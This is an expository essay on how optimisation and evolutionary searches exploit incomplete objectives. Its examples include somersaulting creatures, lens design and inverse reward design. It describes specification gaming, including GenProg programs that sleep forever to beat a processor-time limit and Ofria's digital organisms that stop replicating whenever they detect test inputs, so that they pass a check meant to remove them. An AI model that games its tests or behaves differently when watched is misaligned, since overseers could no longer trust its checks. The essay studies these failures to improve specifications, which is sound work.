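The effort a strange result deserves depends on how often such results are right, which nobody knows. But even if few are right, running cheap checks first can make it affordable to find them. Suppose one strange design in 100 is right and a prototype costs $1 million. Building all 100 would cost $100 million. If a $1,000 simulation rejects 95% of the wrong designs and keeps the right one, about six designs remain to be built, and the total falls to about $6 million. If the simulation also rejects the right one, the company spends about $5 million on five failures and may conclude that strange designs never work.

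## Ways to put the missing knowledge into the specification

After an expert checks a strange design and finds it useless, the objection can go into the specification before the next run. Lehman and colleagues write that unacceptable results can prompt discussion that leads to a more explicit understanding of the problem. Somebody must first turn "this is ridiculous" into a condition a program can evaluate.

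### From a rejected solution to a written requirement

Karl Sims went through this cycle when he evolved creatures to move over land. He scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel farther. Sims had hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. The general objection was that a creature should not score points from the energy stored in its starting posture. He therefore gave every creature time to collapse before scoring began, and ran the search again.

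The difficult step is turning an objection to one bad solution into a general rule. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, but some of the results were motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, which a motionless tower cannot raise. The next search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air, which improved the score nearly tenfold. Krcah had ruled out towers, but his real objection to them was that they did not leave the ground. Scoring the height of the whole body's lowest point at each moment would have ruled out both tricks.

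For the thick lens, a designer could similarly limit the thickness of the first element, of every element, or of the whole lens. Limiting only the first element would still allow 20 metres of glass in the second, and limiting every element would still allow 20 metres of air between two of them. A rule can also be too strict. A 20 cm limit on every element would exclude the lens that won the 1990 contest. Before the next run, the designer can test a proposed rule on old designs to check that it rejects the absurd ones and accepts those that experts consider good.

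### Evolved programs as a way to discover requirements

In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed using genetic programming, an algorithm that evolves programs, to study a problem before anyone writes the real software. He suggested evolving many programs from a first draft of the requirements, seeing where they fail, and taking the results back to the client. He cites an estimate that finding a defect in the field can take up to 1,000 times as long as finding it while writing the requirements.

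His pilot experiment used the aircraft-braking problem, which this paper places on a runway instead of a carrier deck. He ran the search 25 times under each of 16 settings, kept the best program from each run, and tested all 400 on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. The requirements were to stop the aircraft within 335 metres, keep the force in the cable below 360 kilonewtons, keep the deceleration below 2.8 g, and stay within the structural limit of the aircraft's hook. The failures suggested several questions for the client:

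| What the evolved programs did | Question for the client |
|---|---|
| None exceeded the cable limit | Would a weaker, cheaper cable do? |
| Failures on hook force clustered near the few masses and speeds for which the requirements gave a limit | Should the limit vary smoothly with mass and speed? |
| Most decelerated light, fast aircraft too hard, often only slightly | Could the limit rise a little, and will such aircraft ever land here? |
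| Some braked more gently but overran more often, and others did the reverse | Which failure matters more? |

Some of these failures may be due more to the programs than to the requirements. An aircraft that enters at 100 metres per second and slows evenly to a stop over 335 metres decelerates at only about 1.5 g, so a controller could in principle stay well below the limit. Feldt suspected that the programs did not measure the aircraft's mass properly. He acknowledged that evolved programs may behave differently from those that people write, and that his had no memory of their own. He also had a simulator from earlier research, which most projects lack at this stage.

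The experiment was more useful for questioning written requirements than for finding missing ones. Feldt counted failures on four stated criteria, so the counts could not include a condition nobody had stated. Someone would have had to notice the missing condition while examining the landings, as Feldt noticed the suspiciously perfect scores in his earlier experiment.

Feldt found that the evolved programs showed little potential for real fault-tolerant software but were useful for exploring trade-offs between requirements, according to his thesis abstract, reproduced in Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Robert Feldt*. He followed this up with a design for an interactive tool in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002). According to Lehman and colleagues, his early work helped to establish search-based software engineering, which applies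 such searches to problems in software development.

### Five places for a new condition

A designer who has written down a condition still has to decide where to put it. There are five main options:

| Place | What the expert must supply | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bound | A limit on a measurable quantity | The search goes right up to a limit that was too generous, or the limit excludes a good design |
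| Penalty | A measure of the fault and a weight | The weight is too small to matter or so large that it spoils the design |
| Further objective | A measure, and later a choice among compromises | With many objectives, few candidates are clearly better than others |
| Narrower encoding | A form that every good solution shares | Good designs of any other form never appear |
| Expert who chooses during the run | Judgements on many candidates | The expert tires, or cannot see the fault |

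A hard bound makes the program reject or repair any candidate beyond a limit, as the minimum-distance rules for atoms do. In the invented lens example, the image error contains the term 1/(1 + t), which shrinks as the thickness t in millimetres grows, so a limit of 250 mm produces a lens exactly 250 mm thick. The expert therefore has to set the limit at a thickness that would be acceptable as the answer, not just one that rules out absurd lenses.

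If all illegal candidates get the same bad score, the search cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless design. Feldt dealt with this by splitting the penalty for overrunning the runway. Every overrun received 80% of the maximum penalty, and the remaining 20% depended on how fast the aircraft was still moving at the end. With a maximum of 1,000 points, an aircraft that had almost stopped would receive a penalty of just over 800. That is still far worse than stopping in time, but it rewards programs for coming closer.

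#### The weight of a penalty

A penalty lets the search exceed what the expert would like, at a price. In the lens example, the designer can add λ for every millimetre of thickness, so that the search minimises

1/(1 + t) + λt

One more millimetre reduces the first term by about 1/(1 + t)² and increases the second by λ. The best thickness is where the two are equal, which gives

t = 1/√λ − 1

| Weight λ | Best thickness |
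|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 mm |
| 0.001 | 31 mm |
| 0.0001 | 99 mm |
| 0.000001 | 1 m |
| 0.00000001 | 10 m |

All five rows penalise thickness, but the last still produces an absurd lens. The expert's judgement goes into the weight, which sets how much the image must improve to justify another millimetre of glass. A designer who considers 30 mm right can work backwards to λ = 1/(1 + 30)², or about 0.00104. A real lens has no such formula, so the designer has to try several weights and look at the results. Choosing the weight of the regularisation term in the seismic problem takes the same kind of judgement.

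A weight is also valid only for the objective it was chosen for. If somebody later multiplies the image error by 100 but leaves λ at 0.001, the best thickness grows from 31 mm to 315 mm.

Designers often penalise only the amount by which a candidate breaks a limit. In *Lens-Descriptor Guided Evolutionary Algorithm for Optimization of Complex Optical Systems*, Antonov, Tukker and colleagues (2026) square each violation and multiply it by a weight of 10 for lost rays or 1 for four other faults, including glass or air gaps too thin to manufacture. A squared penalty is weak just beyond the limit. If the invented lens has a squared penalty and a thickness limit of 30 mm, the best-scoring thickness exceeds the limit by about 0.0005 mm when the weight is 1, but reaches 90 mm when the weight is one millionth.

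#### Objectives, encodings and human choice

A designer can postpone choosing a weight for the missing quantity by making it a separate objective. The program then keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all objectives at once. For the invented lens, with image error and thickness as the objectives, it finds a good compromise at every thickness, from a thin lens with a poor image to a 20-metre lens with a nearly perfect one. The absurd lens may still appear in the results, but the designer can choose a sensible one instead. This approach suits quantities that a computer can measure but an expert cannot easily weigh against the other objectives, such as tolerance to manufacturing errors.

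Scoring candidates on separate objectives works less well as the list of objectives grows. If two candidates are random and the objectives are independent, the chance that the first beats the second on all of them is 1 in 4 for two objectives and 1 in 1,024 for ten. With many objectives, the program therefore has little basis for choosing between candidates. Separating the objectives also doesn't correct a poor measure. Gagné's cost objective, for example, included the price of glass but not the labour.

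A narrower encoding removes the unwanted candidates. Kononova, Shir and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the Multiplicity of Solutions in Optical Lens Design*, searched for three-element lenses by varying only the six surface curvatures. They fixed the thicknesses, which they say contribute little to performance, and the types of glass. This encoding rules out a 20-metre lens, but also any better lens that needs a different glass. Antonov and colleagues considered only lenses whose first surface has positive curvature, and plan to include the others later. They state this restriction, so it is less likely to be left out by accident than the thickness limit at Laval.

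An expert who chooses among candidates during the run can use tacit knowledge without putting it into words. The main drawback is the time this takes. One of Gagné's runs on the quartet problem covered 62,500 lenses, which would take about 87 hours to judge at five seconds each. Showing the expert only a few candidates per generation saves time, but then most of the selection depends on the written score again. The expert also judges only what is on the screen. A drawing makes a 20-metre lens obvious but doesn't show how much a small error in thickness would blur the image. And unless somebody records the reasons for each choice, the next project can't use them.

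If an expert can name a measurable limit, a hard bound takes the least work to add and is the easiest remedy for others to check. A penalty or an additional objective makes more sense when the expert would accept some of the fault in exchange for something else. Having people choose among the solutions is worth the effort mainly for qualities that nobody can measure.

### Many good designs instead of one

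Planners of public works had a related problem long before the thick lens. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, assume that a model will remain incomplete. They call what the model cannot include "implicit knowledge", and argue that people can apply it only when they see alternatives that differ visibly in the relevant respect. A planner who sees only one optimal plan for a flood plain may not think of an objection. The planner may realise at once why one plan is better after seeing a second that costs about the same but puts the housing elsewhere.

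The method first finds the best plan according to the model. It then adds a penalty for every decision that plan used and solves the problem again, which pushes the next plan towards different decisions. In a small route-finding example, the penalty for reusing a link was 5, the cost of the most expensive link in the network. The first three alternatives cost 8, 11 and 8, excluding penalties. Choosing the size of this penalty takes much less care than weighting an ordinary one, because it only has to produce variety.

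*Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, a 1982 paper by Brill, Chang and Hopkins, describes a related method called Hop, Skip and Jump. The planner sets a target for each modelled objective, and the program searches for plans that meet the targets but differ as much as possible from earlier ones. On a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, the method found plans that performed well on the modelled objectives but had very different land-use patterns. Chang, Brill and Hopkins later tested other methods, including a random one, on a wastewater system.

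Searching for several very different designs might help the designer of the invented lens. With the best curvature, every lens thicker than 19 mm has an image error below 0.05, which is too small to see. The search might return lenses 19 mm, 300 mm and 20 metres thick that meet this target, and the designer would choose the 19 mm one.

Some lens designers now search this way because, according to Kononova and colleagues, manufacturability, cost and other factors are unknown in advance but may decide the final choice. Their algorithm kept 20 groups of candidates apart so that they would not all converge on one design. Earlier researchers had identified 21 good designs for this three-element lens. The algorithm found 18 or 19 of them in each of five runs, and the whole study found 540 new ones, similar in shape to the known designs but sometimes with better scores.

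Antonov and colleagues extended the idea to a six-element camera lens with 24 variables, including the choice of glass. They define a type of design by its glasses and by which surfaces curve outward or inward. The program samples 50 types at a time, searches within each for several good lenses, and favours features that the best types share. On average over five runs, it produced 14,741 candidates of 636 types in about an hour on a large computer. A single CMA-ES run with the same number of evaluations found about 400 solutions.

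The best lens from the new method scored 0.0003, compared with 0.00007 for a reference design after tuning (lower is better). Antonov and colleagues call this slightly worse. The score is the square of the blur spot's size plus penalties, so if the penalties are negligible, the new lens's spot is about twice as large. That may be acceptable, since they suggest using these lenses as starting points.

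An expert cannot inspect 14,741 lenses, and many of them are not worth inspecting. Before the final refinement, their scores ranged from 0.0007 (the best) to 2.0 (the worst). Hopkins and colleagues wanted only a small set of alternatives because an analyst can't cope with more. The alternatives also have to differ in ways that matter. If all 636 types are hard to build, differences in glass and curvature won't help the workshop. Antonov and colleagues plan to add manufacturing tolerances and cost.

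### The written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) leaves the objective as written but interprets it less literally. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The paper therefore treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and as little evidence of what the designer would want elsewhere.

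Their example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and forgets that the real world may contain lava. The program asks which intentions could have led the designer to write this reward. By Bayes' rule,

P(intention | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intention) × P(intention)

In the model, designers tend to write rewards that produce the behaviour they really want on the test maps. A designer who wanted the robot to seek out grass would be unlikely to write a reward that steers it away from grass, so that preference becomes improbable. The test maps contained no lava, so a designer who wanted the robot to avoid lava and one who wanted it to seek lava out could have written the same reward. Every preference about lava therefore remains as probable as it was before.

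The robot then needs a way to act cautiously under this uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point and stepping on lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes eight.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
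| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the worst case rather than the average takes the detour instead of walking into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a rule of this kind in simulations, and their robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. The rule still worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground, because lava produced unfamiliar readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target, because some lava looked like the target.

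The same reasoning could apply to the quartet lens. If a designer has seen a merit function work only on lenses of ordinary size, the function provides little evidence about lenses 20 metres thick, so a cautious search would avoid them. Nobody would need to set a thickness limit, but the search would have to treat thickness as something the designer might care about.

A cautious search also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would walk around a giant pot of gold just as it walks around lava. A lens search built this way might likewise reject an unfamiliar design that works. The researchers expect the key improvement to be asking the designer about uncertain cases, which would also show the designer which question to answer. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true intention, and it assumes a simple weighted sum of features.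 The experiments used rewards the researchers had chosen or drawn at random, not the mistakes of real designers.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses a related Bayesian method that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It calls this a principled way to handle ambiguity, but adds that someone must carefully choose a prior to suit the true reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), which cites inverse reward design, deals with cases where the evidence fits more than one reward.

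*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the uncertainty to the designer instead of the robot. It defines specification uncertainty as a designer's uncertainty about which written function would express their own preferences, before they have had time to work it out. This is a good description of the knowledge an expert could state if asked. It fits tacit knowledge less well, because the definition assumes that people could fully specify their preferences given enough time.

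### Whether the patching ends

Most projects simply correct the specification whenever something goes wrong. This failed for Punch and the physicists, who gave up after the second violation. Nobody knows whether a third version of their energy model would have worked. Several other searches in the Lehman collection needed only a few corrections:

| Search | How it went wrong | Correction | Reported outcome |
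|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that should learn which foods are poisonous | Food and poison always alternated, so the networks learned to alternate too | Random order | Problem solved |
| Soft robots that should move across the ground | Small robots sank into the ground between time steps, and the simulator pushed them out | More damping, a larger minimum size and a new rule for the time step | System patched to give more realistic results |
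| GenProg, with a limit on processor time | Programs slept forever, which used none | Changes to the fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour | Working repairs eventually |
| Krcah's jumping creatures | Towers, then somersaults | A new measure of height, which led to the somersaults | No further correction reported |

Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication while he studied how they cope with harmful mutations. At first, his system tested each new mutant separately and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms then evolved that stopped replicating whenever they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so many passed the test by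 chance. The third version, which worked, tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Ofria's last rule measured what he cared about where it mattered, while his earlier ones relied on a separate test. Krcah's new score still measured a stand-in for jumping. The physicists' patch ruled out one impossible arrangement but left the rest of the energy formula unchanged. These cases suggest that a correction lasts longer when it measures the real goal more directly, but there are too few of them to establish this.

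Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that patching can be complete. They accept that a designer can usually fix any failure once somebody has identified it. Their concern is that a very capable system in a complex environment has too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

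information in bits ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, and D measures how far the required safety exceeds what an uninformed objective would achieve. If only one outcome in 100 is acceptable by chance and the designer wants an acceptable result 99% of the time, D is about 6.5 bits. If each outcome is also attainable in only one environment in a million, any single good outcome the designer names will probably be out of reach, so the objective has to cover a great many alternatives. The bound is then 6.5 million bits, or about 0.8 megabytes. For a system that manages software for an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues think describing a single outcome could take terabytes and a safe objective might need millions or billions of them.

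The proof assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, which is rarely true in engineering. A single limit on thickness rules out countless lenses, and a designer can always make a lens that obeys it. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that are all equally good, and argue that in the energy-grid example a whole group may be as hard to attain as a single outcome. But if a few large groups cover most cases and some are always attainable, a is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The theorem is therefore more reason to worry about a system that acts freely in the world than about a lens described by 15 numbers.

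They also prove that, under a mild condition, some objective will give better results than an uninformed system if the optimisation is limited enough, however little information the designer can supply. In practice, limiting the optimisation means stopping early or staying close to a known starting point, which risks missing the best designs.

We can't tell from the anecdotes how often patching succeeds, because they were selected for being surprising. Better evidence would come from teams that recorded every rejected solution, the correction that followed and the next result, including in projects they later abandoned. Patching would be working if new kinds of fault became rarer from run to run. A team that found each correction produced another fault as bad as the last would do better to change the encoding or the simulator, or to have an expert choose among several designs.

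A team can also estimate how common the remaining faults are. If experts examine 60 results from independent runs and find no new faults, the true rate of such faults is probably below 5%, since at a rate of 5% they would find none in 60 results only about one time in 20. The estimate applies only to that search, so the experts would have to start counting again after a change to a stronger algorithm or a wider encoding.
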